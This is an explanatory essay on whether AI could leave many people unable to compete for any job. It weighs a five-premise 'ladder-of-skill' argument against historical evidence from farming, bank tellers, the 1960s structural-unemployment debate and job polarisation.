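# Could AI leave many people unable to compete for any job? The ladder-of-skill argument and the evidence

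## Why have machines not caused lasting unemployment so far?

Technological unemployment is a lasting loss of work caused by machines, rather than a spell between jobs. The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in 1930. Susskind (2021) recounts in *Technological Unemployment* that Keynes expected it to occur if people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. The fear has returned with one machine after another, most recently artificial intelligence (AI). It has so far proved wrong for whole economies, though some trades have permanently lost most of their work. Judging whether AI could leave many people unable to compete for any job therefore requires knowing how people kept finding work after earlier machines.

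The unemployment rate alone is a poor guide because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Economists also watch labour force participation, the share of a group that is working or looking for work. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment*, a blogger's 2018 review of the evidence, puts participation among American men of prime working age at about 97% in the 1950s and 88% in 2018, though official unemployment was near a historic low that year. Analysts disagree about how much machines contributed to the fall in participation.

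A task is a unit of work within a job. Most jobs include many tasks, and a machine may do only some of them. The wage floor is the lowest pay at which a person can or will work, and it depends on subsistence, law, benefits and the cost of employing anyone. Working horses fell below their wage floor in the early twentieth century, when the value of their work fell below the cost of their feed, according to a passage by the historian Gregory Clark reprinted on Slate Star Codex. Comparative advantage means being relatively less bad at one task than at others, which can make trade worthwhile even for someone who is worse at everything.

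Many past warnings that machines would cause mass unemployment have proved false. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson created a national commission on automation, which concluded that the United States should guarantee a minimum income to support workers through the coming disruption. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, point out that the disruption did not come, and that a substantially larger share of the population has a job now than in 1964. This comparison somewhat favors the optimistic view, because women were entering paid work in great numbers over the same decades while men were leaving it. Still, an economy that was running out of work could hardly have employed so many new workers.

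### How economies absorb displaced workers

When a machine takes over a task, the firm needs less labour for each unit it makes. If nothing else changed, some of its workers would lose their jobs and find no others, but other things do change, starting with the price of the product.

Weaving is the classic example. According to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose. Competition pushed the price of cloth down along with its labour cost, and customers bought far more of it. Because each yard took a fiftieth of the labour it had before, output had to grow more than fiftyfold before the mills needed more weavers than they had at the start. Demand can grow that much for few products. When customers already have about as much of something as they want,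 a lower price does little to bring the jobs back. Bessen's figure covers only factory jobs, so it leaves out people who had woven by hand at home.

But customers who pay less for cloth and do not want fifty times as much of it spend the money they save on something else, which somebody also has to produce. Susskind calls this the "bigger pie" effect. He also describes a "changing pie" effect, in which people start to want different things as they grow richer. British farms employed 3.2 million people in 1860 and employ about 380,000 today. British manufacturing has 40% of the workers it had in 1948. Neither decline left vast numbers of people without work, because the country was by then spending its much larger income on things that farms and factories do not produce.

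Economists call overlooking this the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. Susskind relates how Lawrence Summers, one of the three economists behind the study of American jobs above, recalled the attitude at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s: only the foolish expected automation to use up the jobs, while the clever understood that more output means more income and therefore more demand. This argument correctly answers the lump-of-labour belief by showing that there will be more work to do, but it doesn't show whether people or machines will do it.

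Machines can also raise the value of the tasks they leave to people. A weaver who minds several power looms produces many times as much cloth as one at a hand loom, so the skill of keeping them all running is worth correspondingly more to the mill. Bessen reports that weavers' wages rose sharply relative to other workers' wages in the late nineteenth century. Factory wages had first stagnated for decades, until technical skills and training became standardised enough for employers to recognise what a worker had learned at another firm.

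Finally, new tasks appear. There were no software developers before computers, nor electrical engineers before electricity. Desktop publishing put typographers out of work but created more jobs for graphic designers. Automated telephone systems replaced switchboard operators, while firms hired more receptionists to deal with people in person. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) supplies the terms most economists now use for these changes: displacement, when machines take over tasks from people, and reinstatement, when new tasks arise in which people have a comparative advantage. Reinstatement raises the demand for labour.

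Displacement and reinstatement don't have to balance. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The balance can also differ between groups of workers at the same time. Deming and colleagues describe research by David Autor and others that matched patents to new job titles recorded in the census from 1940 onwards. Between 1940 and 1980, inventions that replace labour mainly affected production workers, whose share of employment shrank, while inventions that extend what a worker can do largely affected office clerks, whose share grew.

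Even when there is enough work in total, displaced workers may not get any of it. They may lack the skills for the new jobs, live too far away, or refuse work that clashes with their identity, as some former factory workers are said to refuse jobs in nursing and care. Susskind calls this frictional technological unemployment. Structural technological unemployment would be a shortage of work itself. Demand for labour would be so low that some people could not earn enough to make working worthwhile, even if they had the right skills and lived in the right place. There are many historical examples of frictional unemployment, but the fear about AI concerns the structural kind.

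### The shift out of farming

The move out of farming is the largest change in the history of work. About 90% of Americans were farmers in 1790, according to Slate Star Codex. Deming and colleagues used census records to calculate each broad occupational group's share of all American jobs from 1880 onward. Farmers and farm labourers held more than 40% of jobs in 1880. Their share fell by about 4 percentage points a decade, reached roughly 3% in 1970, and is now below 2%.

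The machines behind this took a long time to spread. Inventors had built steam-powered threshing machines by the early 1800s, but farmers kept threshing by hand or with horses until the 1860s, when steam traction engines made threshing more than a hundred times as productive. The engines took another half-century to reach most farms, and American farming was fully mechanised only after petrol tractors arrived in the late 1910s and early 1920s.

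Farm output kept rising as people left the fields, so their leaving caused no food shortages. Blue-collar work in factories, construction, transport and repair held steady at about 40% of jobs from 1880 to 1960. Because the total number of jobs was growing fast, that steady share meant millions of additional jobs. Clerical work grew as well. After 1960 the blue-collar share fell, reaching 20% by 2010, but professional jobs made up the difference. Managers, engineers, teachers, doctors and other professionals went from under 10% of employment in 1880 to about 45% in 2024.

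The pace of the shift out of farming probably mattered as much as the kind of work people moved into. At 4 percentage points a decade, much of the change could happen as farmers retired and their children took up other work, without many people having to change trades in middle age. Census shares don't show how much of it happened that way, because they describe each decade's workforce as a whole and do not follow individuals. They would look the same whether a displaced farmhand found a better job in town or spent years in poverty before a son or daughter found one. They do show that nearly two-fifths of the economy's labour moved into other work.

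Computers had a milder effect than tractors, at least at first. Deming and colleagues measured how quickly the mix of occupations changes and found that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period since 1880, although the mix has shifted faster since the pandemic.

### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank tellers are the favourite modern example. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and had about 400,000 of them by 2010. The machines handed out cash and took deposits, which had been most of a teller's work. Many people expected teller jobs to collapse, but the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to a passage by Autor that Slate Star Codex quotes. The workforce grew faster, so tellers became a smaller share of it.

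Bessen gives two reasons. First, cash machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the tellers needed at the average urban branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks used the savings to compete for customers by opening more branches, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Second, the remaining tellers' work changed. With less cash to count, they got to know customers, especially small businesses, and sold them loans, cards and other products with good margins.

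Urban branches went from 20 tellers each to 13, a cut of 35%, while the number of branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes leave the total number of urban tellers about 7% below where it began. The new branches therefore made up for most of the saving in labour, and something else must also have supported the national count. Cash machines were not the only cause of the new branches either. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) traces the long expansion to the deregulation of the 1980s and 1990s, which set off a wave of mergers and acquisitions. If the old restrictions had stayed in place, many more tellers might have lost their jobs to the same machines.

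The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and then fell by roughly 20,000. Closures outnumbered openings in every year from 2010, and banks shut more than 4,000 branches in 2020 alone. Customers had begun to bank on their phones. Narayanan and colleagues find that banks closed branches most readily where depositors shop around for the best interest rate, since those customers are also the most comfortable with digital banking and miss the branch least. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, a commentary from an investment firm, contrasts the cash machine, which automated a task, with mobile banking, which automated most of the trip to the bank. The share of customers who named branches as their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. Lower running costs had encouraged banks to open more branches, but they were not enough reason to keep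 branches that customers no longer visited.

Teller jobs also declined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, a survey of employers, recorded 607,960. The 2012 edition of the bureau's *Tellers*, which used a separate official series, gave a figure of 560,000 for 2010 and forecast 1% growth by 2020. That edition already listed online and mobile banking as a threat to teller jobs, so the forecasters had identified the cause but badly underestimated its effect. The 2026 edition of *Tellers* gives a figure of 339,200 for 2025, about 39% below the 2010 figure, and projects a further 13% fall by 2035.

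An occupation can shrink like this without mass dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 26,800 openings for tellers a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work, while the number of teller jobs falls by only about 4,500 a year. Banks can make most of those cuts by leaving some vacancies unfilled. Tellers who leave can also qualify for other jobs. Tellers need a high-school diploma and brief training, about a month according to the 2012 description. Customer service representatives need the same diploma, and their median pay in 2025 was $44,770, compared with $43,030 for tellers.

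Promotion looks harder for tellers than it used to be. Many tellers move up to loan officer, a job for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed a high-school diploma as the usual entry requirement in 2012 and now lists a bachelor's degree. Some of that difference may come from how the bureau classifies jobs. Schickling lists occupations that digital banking created, including cybersecurity analysts and payment-platform engineers, but many former tellers seem unlikely to move into those jobs after a month's training. None of these figures tracks what individual tellers did next.

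Farmhands and tellers lost their tasks to very different machines a century apart, but the wider economy kept employing people for the same two reasons. The displaced workers, or at least their children, could learn other work that employers wanted done, and the machines could not yet do that work. A threshing machine was no use on an assembly line or in an office, and a cash machine could not persuade a shopkeeper to take out a loan. All the ways of absorbing labour depend on these two conditions. Susskind argues that extra spending and new products raise the demand for people only as long as people can do the newly wanted tasks at a lower cost than machines can. The dispute is over whether that will stay true of enough people and enough tasks.

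## What is the argument that AI will be different?

Farmhands and bank tellers could move to other work because machines could not yet do it. The ladder-of-skill argument is that AI will close this way out for a growing share of people. Automation climbs from less to more demanding work, and people can stay ahead of it only as far as their own ability allows, until many of them cannot compete for any job. The argument has five premises:

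1. Jobs form a single ranking by the ability they demand, and the ranking is the same for people and machines.
2. Machines take over work from the bottom of the ranking upward. The machine level, which is the difficulty up to which machines do the work as well as people and more cheaply, keeps rising.
3. The new jobs that replace the old ones lie above the machine level.
4. People differ in ability, and training can raise it only slowly and only so far.
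5. A person whose ability lies below the machine level has nothing to sell that an employer would buy at or above the wage floor.

None of the five premises requires the amount of work to be fixed. There could be more work than ever, and all of it could still be too difficult for many of the people who need a job. The hiring bar is the lowest level of ability at which a person's work is worth at least the wage floor to some employer. If all five premises hold, this bar is just above the machine level and rises with it.

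### A workforce of 100 people

A hypothetical workforce shows how the premises combine. Suppose 100 people have abilities from 1 to 10, most of them near the middle, and each can do any job up to their own level. Suppose also that there is always enough work above the machines' level for everyone who can do it.

| Level | People with exactly this ability | People out of work once machines reach this level |
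|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 32 |
| 5 | 18 | 50 |
| 6 | 18 | 68 |
| 7 | 15 | 83 |
| 8 | 10 | 93 |
| 9 | 5 | 98 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 |

Even if machines climb the ladder at a steady pace, the number of people they put out of work varies widely from step to step. Five people lose their jobs when machines move from level 1 to level 2, and 18 do when machines move from level 4 to level 5. With machines at level 2, only 7 of the 100 are out of work, and an observer might attribute that to illness, early retirement or a weak economy. Two centuries of recovery from automation are therefore compatible with the argument, provided machines spent that time on the lowest rungs, but for the same reason they are not evidence for it.

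*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. The model ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can do every task below an automation index, I, which rises exponentially. In one extension of the model, each worker's skill level is the most complex task they can perform, and Υ(I) is the share of workers whose skill lies below the index. In the invented workforce, Υ is 0.5 when the index is at level 5.

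Workers below the index earn A, the return on a unit of capital, because a machine can do anything they can. Workers above it earn F_L(K + Υ(I), 1 − Υ(I)), the value of one more scarce worker in an economy with K units of capital and 1 − Υ(I) scarce workers. The replaced workers, Υ(I), enter the formula as additional capital. As the index rises, pay for a shrinking group at the top can grow without limit, while pay for almost everyone else drops to A.

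However, Korinek and Suh's model has no wage floor, so nobody in it is unemployed and replaced workers carry on at low pay. These workers would face lasting unemployment only if the wage, A, were less than they can or will work for, so the argument depends on its premise about the wage floor.

### Removing one premise at a time

Suppose machines have reached level 5, so 50 of the 100 people are out of work. Changing any one premise can greatly reduce that number.

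Different tasks are hard for machines and for people. Korinek and Suh measure a task's complexity by how much computation a machine needs for it, and they note that walking over uneven ground takes far more than adding up a spreadsheet. But their result about workers requires putting people's skills on the same scale. If office and manual work had separate scales, machines might reach level 5 in office work but only level 2 in manual work. A person would then be out of work only if they fell below the machines' level in both. That would happen to 7 people if each person were equally good at both kinds of work, and to 3 or 4 if the two abilities were unrelated. These figures assume that employers would want enough manual workers.

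The order in which machines take over jobs also matters. If machines did the jobs at levels 4 to 6 but none of the easier ones, they would displace 51 people, all of whom could do the easier jobs. Pay in those jobs would probably fall with so many applicants, but nobody would lack the ability to work. If machines instead started at the lowest level and never got past level 3, the number out of work would stay at 17.

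In the past, displaced workers moved into new kinds of jobs, but Korinek and Suh give a reason to doubt that this will happen again. They break jobs down into elementary mental operations and argue that a new job only combines old operations in a new way. For example, prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for an AI system, consists of deciding what result is wanted, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before AI systems existed. If machines can already do every operation in a new job, they can do the job as soon as it appears.

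Society might still reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough such jobs keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. In the invented workforce, enough reserved jobs at level 2 would leave only the two people at level 1 without work. But reserving demanding jobs like those in Korinek and Suh's examples would do little for people near the bottom, so the reserved jobs would have to be ones that most people can do.

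The model gives very different results when people's abilities are limited. In its main version, every worker can do every task, so wages can rise forever despite endless automation, as long as enough very complex tasks remain. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually pass it and everyone's wages collapse. If each worker has a maximum skill, even an endless supply of harder tasks helps only the people who can do them. Training could raise that maximum. If it raised everyone in the invented workforce by two levels, the number out of work would fall from 50 to 17, but it would return to 50 once machines had advanced two more levels. Training therefore has to keep pace with the machines to keep those people in work.

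Finally, people below the machine level might still be able to do work that employers would pay for. If employers would pay the 43 people at levels 3 to 5 slightly less than the wage floor, and a subsidy made up the difference, only 7 people would be out of work. Pay could also recover without a subsidy. Korinek and Suh find that if AI speeds up research enough, A grows quickly, and the pay of workers who earn no more than A rises with it.

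### Three weaker claims

It is easier to defend the claims that AI will cause a painful transition, increase inequality, or eliminate particular occupations. People often offer evidence for these claims as if it supported the ladder-of-skill argument, but each could be true without many people becoming permanently unable to compete for any job. The move to power looms hurt factory weavers badly, but the harm eventually ended. Inequality can rise while everybody has a job. Most farm work disappeared without leaving its former workers unable to do anything else.

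The ladder-of-skill argument goes further than any of these. It implies that people below some level of ability will find no job, in any occupation, that pays enough to live on, and that this will last. A fall in the number of bank tellers is weak evidence for that. A lasting fall in employment among people of low ability, across all occupations and in years when employers are hiring, would be much stronger. Even then, researchers would have to rule out other causes, such as worsening health or changes in benefits.

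### Early versions of the argument

The argument dates back to at least the 1940s. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he described the first industrial revolution as the devaluation of the human arm. He wrote that an American labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. This is the same wage floor that applied to horses.

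Wiener expected the computer to devalue the brain in the same way, beginning with "its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive this second revolution, as skilled carpenters, mechanics and dressmakers had partly survived the first. But people of "mediocre attainments or less", he said, would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He took the warning to senior figures in an American trade union federation. They listened sympathetically, but he judged the labour movement unprepared for a question that went so far beyond wages and conditions.

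Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (quoted at length in Language Log's *AI panics*, 2016), Wiener predicted that the new machines would need ten to twenty years to come into their own. He expected them to take over low-level judgement in offices as well as factories, causing unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". By August 1963, in *God and Golem, Inc*, he was calling unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural".

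The mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not come. The linguist Mark Liberman, who posted the passages on Language Log, thinks Wiener got the timing wrong because he badly underestimated how hard it would be to make machines recognise patterns and control complicated robots. If that is the whole explanation, Wiener may have been right about the direction but much too early. But a forecast is almost impossible to refute if its supporters can always say it was early, so they need better evidence than the passage of time.

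Kurt Vonnegut turned Wiener's idea into a novel, *Player Piano* (1952), after about three years in public relations at General Electric. He spent much of his time there around scientists and their plans for improving the future, according to Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* (2019). A character in the novel credits Wiener by name. In the novel's America, anyone who has no other income and cannot do a job better than a machine must join the army or a public works corps, whose members call themselves the "Reeks and Wrecks" and mend potholes in crews of forty.

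One scene illustrates most of the premises. A father in a bar asks the manager of the local factory what his son should do. The boy studied as hard as he could for the national tests, but 600 candidates were competing for 27 college places and he did not do nearly well enough. He is clever with machines, but the factory takes only people with graduate degrees. The manager suggests a repair shop, but the father and his friends all had the same idea when they lost their own jobs, and he asks how many repair shops the town could possibly support.

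The novel also has exceptions to the ladder. Bartenders, police officers and cab drivers have kept their jobs, which the engineers attribute to machines being uneconomical there rather than to any special talent. Engineers had once opened a fully automatic saloon, which drew long queues on its first day but was almost empty within a week because customers preferred a dingy bar nearby with a human bartender. So in Vonnegut's story, cheap human labour and a taste for human service already protect some jobs that take no exceptional ability.

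*The Rise of the Meritocracy* (Young, 1958), a satire written as if by a sociologist in the 2030s, is the most explicit of these early versions. In it, machines first replace unskilled factory workers, who move into shops and routine clerical jobs until machines take over that work too. By 1988 an official committee concludes that about a third of adults are "unemployable in the ordinary economy" because they lack the intelligence. The government puts millions of them to work as domestic servants. Young was mocking a society that ranks people by test scores, so the figure is a joke about such rankings, not a forecast. Celarent (2009), in *The Rise of the Meritocracy, 1870–2033 by Michael Young*, notes that Young, like everyone else, failed to foresee the rapid shift to a service economy. Many of the people Young's committee judged unemployable would have found service jobs.

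### Comparing machines with job requirements

Unlike these writers, Stuart Elliott tried to measure how close machines had come to the work that people do. For *Anticipating a Luddite Revival* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2014), Elliott read articles published from 2003 to 2012 in two technical magazines, one on AI and one on robotics. The articles described systems with abilities in language, reasoning, vision and movement. Some decided easy insurance applications or scored about as well as the average advanced high-school student on a chemistry exam. Others fetched drinks and laundry in an apartment or drove a car in traffic.

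Elliott then used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database with ratings of the abilities each occupation requires. The scale runs from 1 to 7, with sample tasks to illustrate levels 2, 4 and 6. Elliott combined language with reasoning and vision with movement, and gave each occupation its highest rating in each pair. A job therefore counted as level 4 or below only if none of its abilities was rated higher. About 81% of American jobs met that condition. Elliott compared the research systems with the sample tasks and judged the systems to be roughly at level 4 in all four areas.

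Elliott called the study exploratory and the method "hardly foolproof". A list of abilities can leave out something a job depends on, such as the common sense a receptionist needs when a visitor makes an odd request. It can also miss a machine that does the work in an entirely different way, as the cotton gin did when it removed seeds without copying the fine finger movements of people who did it by hand. Each research system also did only one narrow thing. A robot that fetches drinks and a program that answers visitors' questions together still do less than a hotel worker, who does both and much else on the same shift. One person judged which level each system matched, relying on articles by researchers who had successes to report. The 81% describes what jobs require, not how many jobs machines could do or how many people would lose theirs.

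Elliott's conclusion about the other 19% of jobs may matter more than the figure itself. In principle, machines could take over four-fifths of today's jobs while health care, education, science, engineering and law grew enough to employ everyone. The shift out of farming was about as large, but it took a century and a half, and Elliott was considering a few decades. The sample tasks at level 6 are also hard for many people, and Elliott found it difficult to imagine most of the workforce moving into such jobs. Machines might also reach level 6 within several decades. Elliott later turned to literacy tests, which measure people's abilities directly instead of inferring them from their jobs.

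### Amodei's four reasons

The best-known recent version of the argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude AI models. Amodei accepts the usual account of how labour markets recovered from earlier machines, but gives four reasons to expect AI to be different.

The first reason is that AI is improving faster than people can retrain. In about two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic, although Amodei notes in a footnote that writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. He concedes that speed alone does not rule out an eventual recovery, so this reason supports only the weaker claim that the transition will be painful.

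AI's cognitive breadth is more directly relevant to the argument. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require different knowledge but similar general abilities. If a machine disrupted only one of these fields, new workers in that field could move to the other two. AI is likely to disrupt all three at once, along with many similar jobs. It should also be good at whatever new jobs appear, because it increasingly matches the whole range of human mental abilities. Amodei describes AI as a substitute for human labour in general rather than for particular jobs.

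The reason closest to the ladder-of-skill argument is what Amodei calls "slicing by cognitive ability". Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and Amodei sees the same progression beginning in other office work. Earlier machines threatened people with particular skills, who could learn new ones, but AI may threaten people with lower intellectual ability, which is much harder to change. Amodei fears that they could become an unemployed or very poorly paid "underclass". The evidence from coding shows that the models improved at one kind of work, but not that they displace weaker programmers first, since a tool that writes competent code might also help those programmers catch up.

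Lastly, AI developers can automate the kinds of tasks that earlier machines left for people. If a machine makes widgets but someone still has to load the raw material, that person becomes far more productive and keeps a job. AI companies, however, look for tasks that their models do badly, collect examples and train the next model on them. For example, image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and developers soon fixed this. Such training probably works best where a developer can gather many examples and recognise a good result. It is less clear how it would replace people where a customer wants to deal with a person or the law requires someone to take responsibility.

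In response to objections, Amodei argues that slow adoption by businesses would only delay job losses. People could still do physical work for a while, but powerful AI would speed up the development of robots. Amodei is less sure about jobs that benefit from a human touch, but doubts that there are enough of them for nearly everyone, and also doubts that comparative advantage would keep wages at a liveable level. Amodei expects that AI will eventually be able to do everything. People at the top of the ladder would then be in the same position as those at the bottom, and ability would affect only who loses their work first.

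Amodei has a commercial interest in claiming that AI can replace human labour in general, because the claim makes Anthropic's products seem more valuable. Much of the evidence about coding also comes from inside the company. But Amodei calls for higher taxes on the gains from AI, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, which a company would not normally do to help its sales. None of this establishes whether the four reasons are sound, but the evidence from coding would be stronger if researchers with no stake in the product found the same pattern in other kinds of work.

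## Did earlier automation raise the bar for getting a job?

Amodei's case rests on a few years of progress in AI, but employment records from earlier automation cover more than a century. Those records can test the argument's third premise, that the jobs replacing the lost ones are above the machine level. If that was true of earlier machines, each wave of automation should have made it harder for people with little schooling or low test scores to get work, even in years when employers were hiring.

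### The dispute of the 1960s

American economists argued over this at the start of the 1960s, when each recovery was ending with slightly higher unemployment than the last. *The implications of AI for employment and inequality* (Bárány, 2024) quotes a magazine article from February 1961, which warned that the new industries had "comparatively few jobs for the unskilled or semiskilled", the same people whose jobs machines were eliminating. William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that year that unemployment was largely "structural" and affected less-skilled workers in farming, mining, transport and the blue-collar trades, according to Time's *The Economy*.

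Charles Killingsworth, an economist at Michigan State University, became one of the main defenders of this view and later recounted the debate in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979). He argued that economic change had put a "twist" in the demand for labour. Farm work was disappearing while education, health care and research grew, so employers wanted fewer workers with little schooling and more with a lot. The workforce was adapting, but too slowly. His evidence was that unemployment was rising among less-educated workers and falling among better-educated ones.

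President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers replied that demand was too weak. Whenever the economy recovered, tax revenue rose faster than government spending, which ended the recovery before everyone had a job. The Council expected a large tax cut to bring unemployment down to 4% and to help the least skilled most. It had some evidence from past downturns, when each extra percentage point of national unemployment had added about two and a quarter points to the rate for unskilled workers but only a quarter of a point to the rate for professional and technical workers, because firms tend to keep their technical staff when output drops. A weak economy can therefore be hard to tell apart from one in which employers no longer need unskilled workers.

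To tell the two apart, government economists calculated what unemployment in various blue-collar groups would have been in 1960 and 1962 if the relationships of 1948 to 1957 had still held. For most of the groups they considered vulnerable to machines, actual unemployment was lower than calculated. Killingsworth objected that nobody had claimed the problem began in 1957, and that the official occupational categories were too crude for the test. He pointed out in *Comments on "The Concept of Job Vacancies in a Dynamic Theory"* (Killingsworth, Lester and colleagues, 1966) that nearly half of the "operatives", whom analysts took to be semi-skilled factory workers, worked outside manufacturing, and that the "professional, technical" category included both nuclear physicists and lion tamers.

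The dispute produced testable forecasts. Killingsworth supported the tax cut, but predicted in 1963 that it would not bring unemployment much below 5% before employers ran short of suitable workers. Congress passed the cut early in 1964, when unemployment was 5.4%. About a year later it was 4.8%, and Killingsworth thought further tax cuts could do little more. The Council's new chairman conceded that the cut would not bring unemployment down to the promised 4%, but he believed more stimulus would. Unemployment fell to 4.1% by the end of 1965 and 3.3% early in 1969.

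Many economists considered the matter settled, but Killingsworth argued that the tax cut explained only about a quarter of the 2.1-point fall in the unemployment rate. He attributed 0.9 points to the Vietnam War, which took young men into the forces and encouraged others to enrol in college. He attributed another 0.5 points to government job and training schemes, which grew quickly after statisticians had begun to count their participants as employed, and 0.2 points to a further change of definition. Without these, he calculated, the rate would have fallen only to about 4.9%, very close to his forecast.

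These estimates come from Killingsworth, who was a party to the dispute, and some of his other evidence supports his opponents. Defence industries supplied about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968. War orders are a form of demand, and firms found blue-collar workers to fill them. The finding that best supports Killingsworth is that employment of less-educated men fell between 1965 and 1969, while the economy was booming. But the group was shrinking as older men who had left school early retired, so the fall need not mean that each man's chance of having a job got worse.

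Killingsworth's position was much milder than the ladder-of-skill argument. He complained that the government was proposing a $13 billion tax cut while giving its main training programme about $130 million. Asking for more training makes sense only if displaced workers can learn what employers want. He also expected the problem to return after the war, and unemployment was back at 5.7% in the summer of 1978. But it fell to about 4% in 2000 and 3.5% in 2019, after decades of computerisation and with no military draft to lower it.

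*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) uses the boom of the late 1990s as its main example. Bivens and Zipperer write for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stronger unions, and they blame the troubles of ordinary workers on weak demand and the power of employers. In the late 1990s the internet arrived and technology changed faster than it had in decades, but unemployment fell far enough that many people whom employers had previously shut out got jobs, and wages grew healthily. In the slack job market of the mid-2010s, by contrast, employers with too many applicants programmed their hiring software to reject anyone who had been out of work for six months, and some asked for educational credentials that the work did not require. As the economy recovered, long-term unemployment fell faster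 than total unemployment.

The hiring bar can rise and fall without any change in what machines can do. An employer with fifty applicants can require a diploma for a job that a school dropout could do well, and may waive the requirement when only two people apply. Employment in strong years is therefore far better evidence than employment in recessions of whether automation has raised the bar.

### Job polarisation

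From about 1980, high-paid and low-paid jobs grew as a share of all jobs while middle-paid jobs shrank, both in the United States and in many other rich countries. Economists call this job polarisation. It does not fit the idea that automation removes the lowest-skilled jobs first and then moves up.

The usual explanation is that before machine learning, programmers had to write down every step in advance, so computers were good at tasks that follow fixed rules, such as keeping records, processing bills or cutting metal to a set size. These routine tasks made up much of the work in middle-paid office and factory jobs. Abstract work, such as managing people or designing a product, was hard to write down as rules, and so was manual work in changing surroundings. Scott Alexander, in his 2018 review on Slate Star Codex, gives the examples of a scientist discovering new theories of physics and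 a delivery worker climbing stairs. Computers could do neither, even though most people can climb stairs and very few can do original physics.

Polarisation therefore contradicts the first two premises of the ladder-of-skill argument for this period. A clerk's job usually takes more schooling than a cleaner's, yet computers began replacing clerks first. Jobs that were harder for people were not always harder for machines. The people displaced could still do easier jobs, as in the invented workforce when machines took only the middle levels.

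Wages may also have affected which jobs were automated first. A reader quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Technological Unemployment* suggested that employers automate first where it saves the most money. Replacing a unionised assembly worker recovers the cost of an expensive robot much sooner than replacing a waiter does. Low pay can therefore protect a job that a machine could do. But this protection weakens as machines get cheaper, and it doesn't help someone who cannot live on the pay.

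Deming and colleagues calculate that secretaries, typists, administrative assistants and similar staff fell from 5.8% of all American jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024. Clerks who handled finance, billing and information fell from 2% to 1.1%. Meanwhile, low-paid service work grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s, especially for health aides, cooks, servers and cleaners. Few of these jobs require long schooling, so the bar for getting a job of some kind did not rise much.

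Earlier automation probably raised the bar for getting a well-paid job. About two-thirds of American workers in management and business occupations have a four-year degree, compared with less than a third of those in sales and administrative support. A secretary whose job disappeared could see plenty of vacancies for managers and cleaners, but fewer in between. Deming and colleagues acknowledge that some of the growth in management is only a change of title from "supervisor" to "manager", but they think the work has also shifted from monitoring others towards analysis and decisions.

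### The end of polarisation

Deming and colleagues measure the pace of these changes with an index they call churn. They divide all jobs into about 20 occupational groups and add up how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, counting rises and falls alike. For example, sales occupations fell from 10.8% of jobs in 2012 to 9.1% in 2022, which adds 1.7 points. Business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4.

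By this measure, the most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. Churn was low from 1990 through most of the 2010s, although a widely cited estimate from that decade put nearly half of American jobs at risk from computers. Churn between 2010 and 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s, almost entirely because of changes late in that period.

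Employment polarised strongly from 2000 to 2010 and more weakly from 2010 to 2016. But between 2016 and 2022, the employment shares of low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share of high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than 4. Low-paid service work had stopped growing in the early 2010s, and by 2024 only health support had a clearly larger share of jobs than twenty years earlier. Retail sales fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, losing 850,000 jobs while the economy added more than 19 million.

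This looks more like the ladder-of-skill argument than anything in the previous three decades, since jobs at the bottom were shrinking along with those in the middle, but rising pay in the bottom jobs suggests a different explanation. If people were falling below the hiring bar, more of them would be competing for the remaining easy jobs, and pay in those jobs should have fallen. Deming and colleagues think service work declined mainly because low-paid labour had become scarce and expensive. Restaurants that cannot find staff at the old wage hire fewer people, even though they still have a use for them.

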